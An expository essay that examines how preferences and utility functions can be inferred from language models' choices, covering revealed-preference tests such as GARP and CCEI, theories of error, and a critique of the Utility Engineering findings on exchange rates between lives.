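- The agent maximises its immediate reward, and it gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does in each state and 0 for anything else.
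- The agent minimises its immediate reward, and it gets −1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else.

Each program needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The proof assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer because they have to add information, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for each of chocolate and wine. They support this conjecture with examples from psychology. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

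Any behaviour looks coherent if the agent is assumed to be rewarded for whatever it does. Even a model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A would be maximising its reward every time. A coherence test can rule out some behaviour only if the analyst assigns utility to the options themselves and keeps it the same from menu to menu. Broome's proposal to include context in the description of an option raises the same difficulty.

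### A utility function and its negative

Even a fixed formula for noise leaves one ambiguity. In the Fechner model,

κ[V(A) − V(B)] = (−κ)[(−V(A)) − (−V(B))],

so utility V with scale κ and utility −V with scale −κ give identical choice probabilities on every menu. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's estimated utilities for the sample menu were 4.375 and 9.28, and its scale of 0.284 gave the riskier portfolio log odds of 1.39, or 80% of the choices. If the utilities are instead −4.375 and −9.28 and the scale is −0.284, the log odds are (−0.284) × (−4.905), which is again 1.39.

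The usual reading is that the model prefers higher returns and lower risk, and makes a mistake 20% of the time. The same choices also fit a model that prefers lower returns and higher risk, and makes a mistake 80% of the time. Repeating the choices can't distinguish these readings, and neither can changing the temperature, which rescales both predictions equally. The tremble model has the same ambiguity if the analyst allows an error rate above one half. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

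Analysts normally remove the ambiguity by requiring κ to be positive, which assumes that a chooser tends to pick what it prefers. Buchanan and Foster make this assumption in their theory. In their estimates, they fix the weight on expected return at +1, leave the sign of κ free, and treat positive estimates of κ as confirmation that the models prefer higher returns. The data show that the models tend to choose higher returns, but calling this a preference requires assuming that they tend to choose what they prefer. Fine-tuning does not justify this assumption, because the training signal contains only the product of κ and V, which stays the same if both change sign.

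Reversing a preference ranking does not change the results of tests of transitivity or the independence condition. The reversal cannot create or remove a cycle, and the negative of an expected-utility function is still an expected-utility function. But the reversal does change the conclusion about what the agent wants, and an assistant that acts on the reversed ranking would favor the outcomes the agent least prefers.

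### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that preferences can be inferred. People do it constantly and often agree with each other, which on their argument means that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot establish them. They suggest looking for a small set of these assumptions that would make it possible to learn the rest from data. One attempt they cite starts with a flexible planner that is close to noisy rationality and lets it adapt to a systematically biased agent.

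A complete theory of error is a much stronger assumption, and it lets the analyst infer much more. If an agent is Boltzmann-rational with a positive κ, and the analyst knows its discount rate and how its actions change the environment, unlimited data determine how the reward ranks all possible policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, derive this from earlier theorems. The remaining ambiguity about the reward doesn't affect this ranking, much as the choice of zero and unit on a utility scale doesn't affect the preferences it represents.

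An analyst could also look at how the agent computes its choice, which can distinguish between opposite goals that lead to the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to stay in. She may want to win money, in which case her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. In that case, her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half.

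This works only if the analyst knows that a variable in the algorithm represents the chance of winning. Access to a language model's weights does not by itself provide that knowledge, and neither do its logits, which describe the output but not what produced it.

### When the theory of error is wrong

An analyst who adopts a theory of error can infer a reward from an agent's behavior, but the theory may be false. Skalse and Abate (2022) give exact conditions under which the inferred reward is still good enough, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard for "good enough" requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

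By the weaker standard, Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It meets the stronger standard only if it is wrong about nothing except the value of κ. A theory that assumes the agent never makes errors fails both standards if it is wrong about the agent in any way.

Suppose an agent has three options worth 10, 9 and 0. It picks the best one 90% of the time and trembles the other 10%, picking from all three at random, so it chooses them 93.3%, 3.3% and 3.3% of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best option but infers that the other two are equally good. She would therefore conclude that the agent prefers an even chance of the best or the worst option to a guaranteed middle option, although the gamble is worth 5 and the middle option 9.

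The error can also change which policy the analyst thinks is optimal. Under a rival theory, maximum causal entropy, an agent values unpredictability in its own actions as well as reward. In the example with the ten doors, such an agent may value the room at 5 + ln 10 = 7.30, because it can open any door at random. Discounting reduces this value to 6.57, so the agent walks to the room 83% of the time. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann rationality with κ = 1, and knew the immediate reward was 5, would infer a reward of 7.30 behind each door. She would then recommend walking, even though taking the 5 at once gives more discounted reward.

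Assuming a slightly wrong discount rate can do as much damage. Suppose a reward function adds 990 for entering a state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At a discount rate of 0.99 these amounts cancel exactly and have no effect on behaviour, so an analyst who assumes that rate cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward function includes them. If the true rate is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 on entry, and the inferred reward contains a bonus of 10 for a state the agent may not care about. Larger amounts would give a larger bonus, however small the gap between the two rates.

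Skalse and Abate (2024) measure such errors on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that any mistake in the discount rate, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce an error of about 0.5, which they consider very large. They also prove that two rewards almost as far apart as possible can lead to almost the same behaviour. For example, a chooser whose log odds for option A are 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. A small error in estimating how often a chooser picks A could therefore make its preference look like the opposite one.

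These are worst cases, so they do not show how large the error would be for a typical agent. They also allow almost any reward function. If the analyst correctly assumes that the reward depends on only a few features, many of the troublesome alternatives may disappear. The problem with discounting does not arise in a one-step portfolio choice, but it does for a language model that carries out a long task. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to broader families of error theories. Within such a family, an analyst can assume the wrong theory and still reach the right conclusion.

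### Scoring an agent against a known goal

An experimenter who wrote the reward function still doesn't know whether the trained agent pursues it, since the agent may have learned something else that happened to earn reward in training. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a test of how well a given utility function predicts the agent's actions. For each achievable level of expected utility, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it. It then selects the policy that best predicts the agent's actions and scores the agent by how much better that policy predicts them than random guessing does.

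For a single choice, the most random policy with a given expected utility has the Boltzmann form, so the method in effect tries every value of κ. An agent that always picks the better of two options scores 1 bit, because knowing the utility function removes all uncertainty about a choice that would otherwise be predicted at 50/50. An agent that picks the better option 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The score is meant to reflect how unlikely the agent would be to do well on the utility function by accident.

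An agent that picks the worse option 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because the method includes negative values of κ and so does not distinguish pursuing V from pursuing −V. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* offers an optional adjustment that makes the score negative for any agent that does worse than random.

The score also depends on the theory of error. The trembling agent with options worth 10, 9 and 0 pursues its goal perfectly nine times out of ten. It chooses the middle option only 3.3% of the time, but the best Boltzmann policy gives that option a probability of 35%, so the agent scores 0.63 bits. A prediction that allowed for trembles would score 1.16 bits. A low score may therefore mean that the agent has a different goal, or that it makes a different kind of mistake from the one the measure assumes.

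## Budget choices and tests that need no utility formula

Economists can test whether choices are consistent without a formula for utility or for errors when the choices are purchases from a budget. Suppose an agent buys two goods. When their prices are 1 and 2, it buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). When the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (4, 2). Each purchase costs 10, and the other bundle would have cost 8 at the same prices.

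The agent first bought (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 2) and kept 2 in change, and then did the reverse. If it always prefers more to less, no utility function fits both purchases.

### Afriat's theorem

The cost of bundle x at prices p is p·x, and xₜ is the bundle the agent buys at prices pₜ. Buying xₜ reveals a direct preference for it over any bundle xₛ that would have cost no more (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ). The preference is strict if xₛ would have cost less. Direct preferences can form chains, such as x₁ over x₂ and x₂ over x₃. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain leads from xₜ to xₛ, the agent never reveals a strict direct preference for xₛ over xₜ.

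In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. An analyst can check this by looking for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

For the agent above, these conditions are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

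If the agent instead makes the same two purchases with the prices swapped, it buys more of whichever good is cheaper. Each bundle then costs 8 when the other would have cost 10, so the choices don't contradict each other. Setting both us to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the conditions. For quantities x and y, the resulting utility function is the smaller of x + 2y − 8 and 2x + y − 8. The simpler function xy also explains the purchases. The theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but many may fit the data.

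### Measuring a contradiction

GARP is pass-or-fail, so researchers usually report how far the purchases are from passing. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, researchers count a bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected bundle costs 80% of the chosen one both times, so the CCEI is 0.8. By its own revealed ranking, the agent could have bought something at least as good for 80% of the money.

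Other indices give the same two purchases different scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) defines two of them. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the purchases that are consistent with each other, which is one half here. The Varian index lets the analyst shrink each budget separately and averages the fractions that remain, which gives 0.9. The money pump index measures how much a dealer could extract from the agent. The dealer buys (4, 2) for 8 at the first prices and sells it to the agent for 10 at the second, then does the reverse with (2, 4). The dealer earns 4 on sales of 20, so the index is 0.2.

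The indices can differ sharply. One careless purchase among 25 consistent ones leaves the Houtman–Maks index at 0.96 or above, but it can lower the CCEI a lot, because the CCEI depends on how much every budget must shrink to remove the worst contradiction.

Unlike a theory of error, a CCEI of 0.8 does not predict how often the agent would repeat a choice, and it cannot show whether the agent wasted money or changed its tastes. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that describing a contradiction as waste requires only prices and purchases, while describing it as a change of taste relies on preferences nobody can observe. Waste is therefore the more convenient description, but an agent with random preferences can get a low score without wasting anything.

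The score also depends on the number of purchases. An extra purchase can create a contradiction but never remove one, so an agent with a constant level of noise will tend to score lower on a longer test. Scores from experiments with different budgets are therefore hard to compare.

### GPT-3.5 and later models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave budget tasks to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. In each set of 25 decisions, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices varied from one decision to the next. The study used four pairs of goods: payouts from two risky assets; rewards today and in a month; payments to the decision maker and to a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues collected 100 sets for each pair at a temperature of zero and ran a parallel experiment with 347 people in the United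 States. The table gives the average CCEI.

| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Under the original wording, which stated prices as "1 point = X units", between 81 and 95 of the 100 sets contained no contradiction. The model's scores fell when the prompt stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit", with the budgets unchanged. Each score compares only answers given in the same format, so the drop came from contradictions within the new wording, not between the two wordings. People's scores also fell in some of the tasks, but by less.

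Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 barely changed the scores, though Chen and colleagues excluded 4.7% and 9.8% of the replies, respectively, as unusable. However, the estimated preferences varied more from set to set at higher temperatures. The CCEI can miss this variation because an agent can shift its spending slightly without contradicting an earlier purchase.

Those estimates also cast doubt on what the high scores mean. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with a weight and a curvature parameter. For GPT-3.5, the weight was between 0.501 and 0.512 for all four pairs of goods, and the curvature between 0.466 and 0.520. If both were exactly 0.5, a chooser would divide the points in proportion to how many units of each good a point buys. For example, if a point buys 3 units of one good or 1 unit of the other, three-quarters of the points go to the first. GPT-3.5 may simply have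 applied this rule in all four domains, regardless of what the goods were. People's estimates differed much more between domains, with weights from 0.513 to 0.735 and curvatures from 0.330 to 0.981.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on stock phrases when the format was unfamiliar, such as a "50-50 split" under the reworded prices and "all or nothing" with the list of options. But an agent that always splits its points equally behaves as if its utility were xy and would score 1, as would an agent that always spends everything on the same good. These habits can therefore explain the low scores only if the model switched between rules.

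Larger models tested later did not have this difficulty with lists. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama and Qwen. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 whether they wrote their own allocation or picked one of 21 options. The small models averaged between 0.953 and 0.994 when they wrote their own, and between 0.853 and 0.936 when they picked from the list.

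The small models scored even lower, between 0.739 and 0.889, when a single prompt contained all 25 questions. In the standard version, they answered one question at a time, with the earlier conversation still in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that this format helps a model reason step by step. It also lets the model copy the pattern of its earlier answers, which may explain part of its consistency.

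### Scores that chance can produce

A high CCEI means little if an agent that chose at random would also get one. In the two-purchase example, suppose the agent picks a random point on each budget line. A third of each line lies within the other budget. The agent contradicts itself only when both purchases fall in those stretches, which happens one time in nine. It therefore passes GARP 89% of the time, and its average CCEI is about 0.98, the same as people's average on Chen and colleagues' risk task. If one budget were a larger version of the other, the agent could not contradict itself.

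In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by the share of random choosers that fail it. The share is 11% for the two budgets above and 99.9% for Chen and colleagues' 25 budgets, so GPT-3.5 did not get its scores by luck. But an agent without preferences may not choose uniformly at random. If it splits its points by a mechanical rule, it can pass the test with any number of budgets.

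More goods and more budgets make the test harder to pass. With two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough, but with three, a longer chain of purchases can be inconsistent even when every pair is consistent. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870.

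Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used random choices to decide whether a score was high enough. In October 2024 he asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five moral statements, such as that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. After answering freely once, each model chose from 100 randomly drawn sets of answers in each of 160 rounds. Every set in a round was the same weighted distance from one extreme, such as strong disagreement with everything, so each round worked like a budget in which moving away from the extreme on one statement left less room to move on the others.

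For each model, Seror calculated the CCEI of 1,000 artificial datasets made up of random choices from the same menus. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of these datasets had a CCEI at least as high as the model's. Seven models passed, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have passed, so the result is probably not due to chance alone, but a few of the seven may still be false positives. The other 32 did not do clearly better than random choice.

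The lowest CCEI among the seven was 0.333, far below the scores that people and models get on two-good tasks. Seror treats such scores as lower bounds, since the menus may have left out the answer a consistent model would have picked. He also estimated each model's ideal answers, and most were near the middle of the scale. Random picks from these menus would also average near the middle, so the estimates are weak evidence of moderate moral views.

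Seror's test can show that a model beats random choice. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how much an analyst can conclude when an agent passes. They assume that the analyst draws the budgets at random, that the agent always makes the same choice from the same budget, and that small price changes cause only small changes in what it buys. Under these assumptions, any smooth rule that fits enough purchases must be close to the agent's true rule, even on budgets the agent has not faced.

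From this, Gauthier and colleagues calculate how many purchases an analyst needs to detect, with a chosen probability, an agent whose purchasing rule differs from every utility maximiser's by more than a chosen amount. A pass then means that an agent further than that from maximising utility would probably have failed. The calculation requires a known limit on how sharply purchases respond to prices, which they admit is hard to determine. A language model that jumps from one end of a budget to the other may exceed any reasonable limit. Their framework also treats the random draw of budgets as the only source of chance, so it does not cover a model that gives varying answers to the same prompt.

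### Assigned roles

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports that giving a model a profession makes it much less consistent. Wen had OpenAI's o1-mini answer budget questions as a biotechnology expert (average CCEI 0.127), an economist (0.298) and a basic agent with no speciality (0.916). Wen concludes that specialisation conflicts with economic rationality.

Several of his figures are hard to reconcile. He counts 99 GARP violations for the basic agent and 88 for the biotechnology expert, so the role did not make violations more frequent. He gives GPT-3.5 a CCEI of 0.873 and attributes it to Chen and colleagues, whose own averages under the standard wording were all above 0.996. He says one set of correlations measures agreement with human choices, yet humans score −0.75 on it. His lowest CCEI, 0.127, is also surprising, because two purchases from equal budgets could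 produce it only if the price of each good changed about eightfold between them, in opposite directions.

Wang and colleagues found no such effect. They gave their four models 14 personas, including occupations, and none of the 112 comparisons showed a significant change in CCEI. In games about sharing, cooperation and risk, the same personas changed the models' behaviour in 36% of comparisons. So a role can change what a model chooses without making its choices less consistent. Wen used a different model, so both results could be right, but Wen's needs replication before anyone relies on it.

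None of these budget experiments used a model released in 2026. Buchanan and Foster tested newer models, but with menus of two or three portfolios.

### From some utility function to expected utility

An agent can satisfy GARP without maximising expected utility. Suppose the two goods are payouts that depend on a fair coin, so that (2, 4) pays 2 on heads and 4 on tails. At prices of 1 and 2, this bundle costs 10. The bundle (4, 2) offers the same lottery, an even chance of 2 or 4, for 8. No expected-utility maximiser who likes money would buy (2, 4), but an agent who does so once still has a CCEI of 1, because a single purchase cannot violate GARP.

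Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou published a stricter test in 2020. It tries to assign a utility number to zero and to each amount of money that appears in the agent's purchases. Every purchase must have at least as high an expected utility as any affordable bundle made up of these amounts, and a higher one than any such bundle that costs less. The agent above fails because (2, 4) and (4, 2) have the same expected utility and one of them is cheaper. The test requires no formula for utility and doesn't assume risk aversion. Variants of it cover other theories of choice under risk and uncertainty. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues applied such tests to people's portfolio choices in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026).

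For GPT-3.5, the evidence on expected utility comes from a fitted formula instead. Chen and colleagues estimated that the model gave the better of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 0.508, close to the 0.5 that expected utility requires. The estimate for people was 0.618.

When nobody states the probabilities, a test can check whether one set of beliefs and one utility function explain all the purchases. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition for this when utility is concave. Suppose such an agent buys (2, 4) at prices of 1 and 2. It bought more of the second payout although that payout was twice as expensive, so it must consider the second event at least twice as likely as the first. If it later buys (40, 20) from a budget of 100 at prices of 2 and 1, it must consider the first event at least twice as likely as the second. No fixed belief can explain both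 purchases, but they satisfy GARP because the agent could not have afforded the larger bundle the first time. According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run a test of this kind on a language model.

### Evaluation without correct answers

Andrews argues that results like Afriat's could be used to evaluate AI systems without labelled answers. A program would write budget questions, collect a model's purchases and check them for contradictions. Because GARP is both necessary and sufficient, a model that passes has met every requirement that utility maximisation places on those purchases. Andrews proposes a similar check for probability estimates, which should never allow a bettor a guaranteed profit.

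He would give the model a fixed role within each batch, since different roles may reasonably have different preferences. He would also describe the same budget in several ways and count any contradictions against the model. By this standard, GPT-3.5 would be penalised for conflicts between the two price formats as well as within each one.

Developers could also use the check in training, with 1 − CCEI as a penalty, but the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose an agent buys (2, 4) for 10 at prices of 1 and 2, when (4, 3) would also have cost 10. It then buys (4, 3) for 11 at prices of 2 and 1, when (2, 4) would have cost 8. These choices contradict each other, but the contradiction disappears if the first budget shrinks by any amount. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability when prices are drawn at random from a continuous range, the agent spends its whole budget, and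 each purchase depends only on its own budget. Whole-number prices do not meet these conditions, and neither does a conversation in which the model can see its earlier answers.

Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how heavily to weigh it, and that the CCEI depends too much on the design of the test to be a reliable target. They instead trained a forecasting model on simulated purchases that satisfy GARP, which reduced its error in predicting people's next 5 to 15 purchases by 17% to 18%. They did not test whether this training makes the model's own choices more consistent.

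A model could also bring the penalty to zero by always spending half its budget on each good, whatever the goods are. Andrews accepts that a perfectly coherent model may have a terrible objective, and he recommends these checks only alongside other methods of evaluation and training.

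## One utility scale fitted to 500 outcomes

Budget tests work only for goods with prices. To cover outcomes that nobody sells, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of written descriptions. Their 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They report results for 23 language models, 18 with public weights and five closed, although an appendix lists 33. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best known are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

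The two options appear in the prompt as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

### From answers to utilities

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965, or 7%, but they collected ten answers for each order of the options, or about 179,000 answers per model. They began with random pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and fitted utilities to the answers. Then they repeatedly added 500 new pairs and refitted the utilities, drawing the new pairs from those whose outcomes had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. Pairs with similar utilities are more informative, because a choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact reveals little about the exact utility of either.

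Their theory of error is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. At each comparison, the chooser draws a utility for each option from a normal distribution with that option's own mean μ and variance σ², and picks the higher draw. If the draws are independent, their difference also has a normal distribution, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and a kayak has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The square root of the summed variances is 1, so the chooser picks the horse with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%. If both standard deviations were half as large, the probability would be Φ(1.2), or 88%. Fitting the model means finding the 500 means and 500 variances that best reproduce the observed shares of answers.

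In the Thurstonian model, the option with the higher mean utility is chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances are, so the predicted majority choices always form a ranking. The model is the looser version of the Fechner model that people's choices contradicted in Butler and colleagues' experiment.

A language model's logits for a given prompt are fixed, so the random draws aren't a literal description of how it chooses. A high fitted variance for an outcome therefore means that the choice shares change little as the alternative gets better or worse, not that the model's opinion of the outcome fluctuates.

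### What 92% accuracy measures

Mazeika and colleagues tested each fit on random pairs that they had not used for fitting. They predicted that the model would choose the option with the higher mean utility in most of its answers. This was right for 92.0% of pairs for GPT-4o, and for 50.3% when they replaced the model's answers with coin flips. A fit with 1,000 adjustable parameters can match almost any data used to fit it, so success on new pairs is real evidence of a common ranking.

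The ranking may be coarse, though. Suppose a chooser sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal groups, from terrible to wonderful. It picks the outcome from the better group, or flips a coin if both are in the same group. Two random outcomes share a group about 16.5% of the time, so even a perfect fit would predict only 92% of the choices, the same as for GPT-4o. This chooser is still coherent, since a ranking can contain ties. But you couldn't tell from its accuracy score that it has no preference in most pairs of similar outcomes.

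The score also doesn't depend on the distances between utilities. Predictions of 51% and 99% count the same, and cubing every mean utility would leave the score unchanged. The same ranking with a constant rate of trembles would predict the same winners as the Thurstonian model, so the 92% isn't evidence for normal noise over other theories of error. An AI model that switches between several similar rankings can also get a high score, and only a closer look at repeated choices can reveal the switching.

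Accuracy also doesn't establish what the ranking measures. A program that rated how pleasant each sentence sounded and always picked the more pleasant one would have a utility function too. Mazeika and colleagues therefore need more than a good fit to support their conclusion that value systems have emerged in these models.

### Coherence and capability

They argue, in part, that coherence grows with capability, which they measure by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Across models, MMLU score and held-out accuracy have a correlation of 0.76. More capable models also give more one-sided answers. For GPT-4o, the more popular option received 90.3% of the answers on average. Coin flips gave 58.7%, which is above 50% only because 20 flips rarely split evenly.

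To measure transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices among them formed a cycle. They report that this probability falls sharply as models become more capable, dropping below 1% for the largest. This is hard to reconcile with their separate figure for GPT-4o, whose cycle probability has a reported logarithm of −1.61. That means 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10, and 20% if it is natural. In base 10, the figure for coin flips would be 33%, but flipping a coin for each pair should produce cycles only 25% of the time. They may have handled ties in an unusual way.

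Low cycle rates are also easier to achieve than they seem. The chooser with six groups can produce a cycle only if all three outcomes fall in the same group, so its cycle rate would be about 0.7%.

The fit predicts the wrong winner for 8% of pairs. If these errors were scattered at random around a true ranking, cycles would appear in 0.08 × 0.92 = 7.4% of the sets of three. If the GPT-4o figure is 2.5%, this lower rate suggests that the errors fall mostly on close pairs, as the Fechner and Thurstonian models predict. Alternatively, GPT-4o's own ranking may be more consistent than the fitted one, which is based on 7% of the pairs.

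Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which predict an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations as it processes the outcome's description. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the probe predicted choices little better than chance. As the models got larger, the probes' accuracy approached that of the ordinary fit. The larger models' activations therefore contain the ranking, although a probe can also pick up information that a model doesn't use when it chooses.

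Larger models have utilities more similar to each other than smaller models do, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to overlapping training data. This explanation is consistent with their claim that the models have values, but equally consistent with the models having learned from similar text which events people usually describe as good.

### Lotteries on the same scale

To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, just as for any other outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible results. The average gap between the two is smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between gap and capability. The trend is weaker, with a correlation of −0.68, for events whose probabilities are not given in the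 prompt. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

This comparison tests the theory of error together with expected utility. The distances between outcomes come from choices between lotteries on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, but from how often the chooser picks one outcome over another on a Thurstonian scale. The two scales can differ even for a perfect expected-utility maximiser.

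Suppose such a chooser is indifferent between a mug and a coin flip that pays either a kayak or nothing. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, the mug is then exactly halfway between nothing and the kayak. Suppose also that the chooser picks the mug over nothing 98% of the time and the kayak over the mug 69% of the time. If each option has a variance of 1/2, the Thurstonian utilities are 0 for nothing, 2.05 for the mug and 2.55 for the kayak. If the chooser treats the coin flip like the mug in every comparison, the coin flip also gets 2.05, but the average utility of its two results is 1.28. An analyst would count the 0.77 difference as a departure from expected utility, although the chooser's preferences satisfy the theory exactly.

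A small gap is therefore evidence for both assumptions, and a large gap could come from a failure of either. The gap may also shrink with capability partly because more capable models answer more consistently. If a model answers almost at random, the fitted utilities of lotteries and outcomes are mostly noise and are only weakly related.

A related test used 20 short scenarios about actions and their consequences. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out and leaves. The utility of each starting point should reflect how likely each ending is. More capable models came closer to this, with a correlation of −0.56 between MMLU score and error. When Mazeika and colleagues used unrealistic chances in the calculation, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and didn't shrink with capability. This makes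 it less likely that the method would find the pattern whatever the utilities were.

Utility Engineering also compared the fitted utilities with answers to open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum an AI model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 36.6%. How good these rates are depends on the number of options, since a random choice among five would match 20% of the time. Perfect agreement shouldn't be expected, because the Thurstonian model treats choices as variable. If the best painting's utility is 0.5 higher than its closest rival's, and their variances add up to 1, the Thurstonian model predicts that the best painting will be chosen over that rival only 69% of the time.

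### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The finding that attracted the most attention was a set of exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. In a separate comparison of years of healthy life, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

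They calculated these rates in two steps. First, they treated each number of lives in each country as a separate outcome and fitted its utility as before. Then they fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two countries' curves have the same height. If both curves have the same slope a, N₁ lives in the first country are worth as much as N₂ in the second when

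N₂/N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂)/a).

The exponential makes the exchange rate very sensitive to the slope. If b₁ − b₂ is 0.46 and the variances again add up to 1, the model chooses one life in the first country over one in the second 68% of the time, which is a clear but moderate preference. The table shows the exchange rate this gives at different slopes, which are invented for illustration and aren't estimates for GPT-4o.

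| Slope a | Share choosing ten lives over one in the same country | Exchange rate | Exchange rate if b₁ − b₂ is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 10 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 99 | 270 |

When the numbers of lives are equal, the preference between the two countries is the same in every row, and only the sensitivity to the number of lives changes. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from either a strong preference for one nationality or a weak response to how many people survive. In the third row, the model would let nine extra people die almost a third of the time even when everyone is from the same country.

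Errors in the utilities have a similar effect. Mazeika and colleagues excluded any good whose mean squared error around its curve was above 0.05, so they accepted typical errors of up to 0.22. With a slope of 0.2, a shift of that size is equivalent to tripling the number of lives. Errors at different quantities partly cancel out when the curve is fitted, but an error shared by all quantities for one country shifts b by the full amount.

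If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. Suppose the slope is 0.25 for the first country and 0.2 for the second, and one life in the first is worth ten in the second. A hundred lives in the first country are then worth about 3,160 in the second, a rate of nearly 32 to one.

The reported rates compare whole groups, each considered alone. Economists usually use "rate of exchange" to mean something else, which is how much of one good a chooser would give up for a little more of another. The difference also matters on a logarithmic curve, where one more life adds roughly a/N to the utility. If two countries have the same slope and 100 survivors each, saving one more person adds the same amount in both, whatever the values of b.

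GPT-4o answered many separate questions about which of two states of the world it preferred, and the trade of ten Americans for one Japanese person was calculated from two curves fitted to those answers. The phrase "willing to trade" suggests that GPT-4o would sacrifice the ten to save the one if it had to decide, for example while dividing a medical budget, but it was never given such a decision. The calculation is weak evidence of how it would advise a hospital, where the prompt would include the task, the people involved and the consequences.

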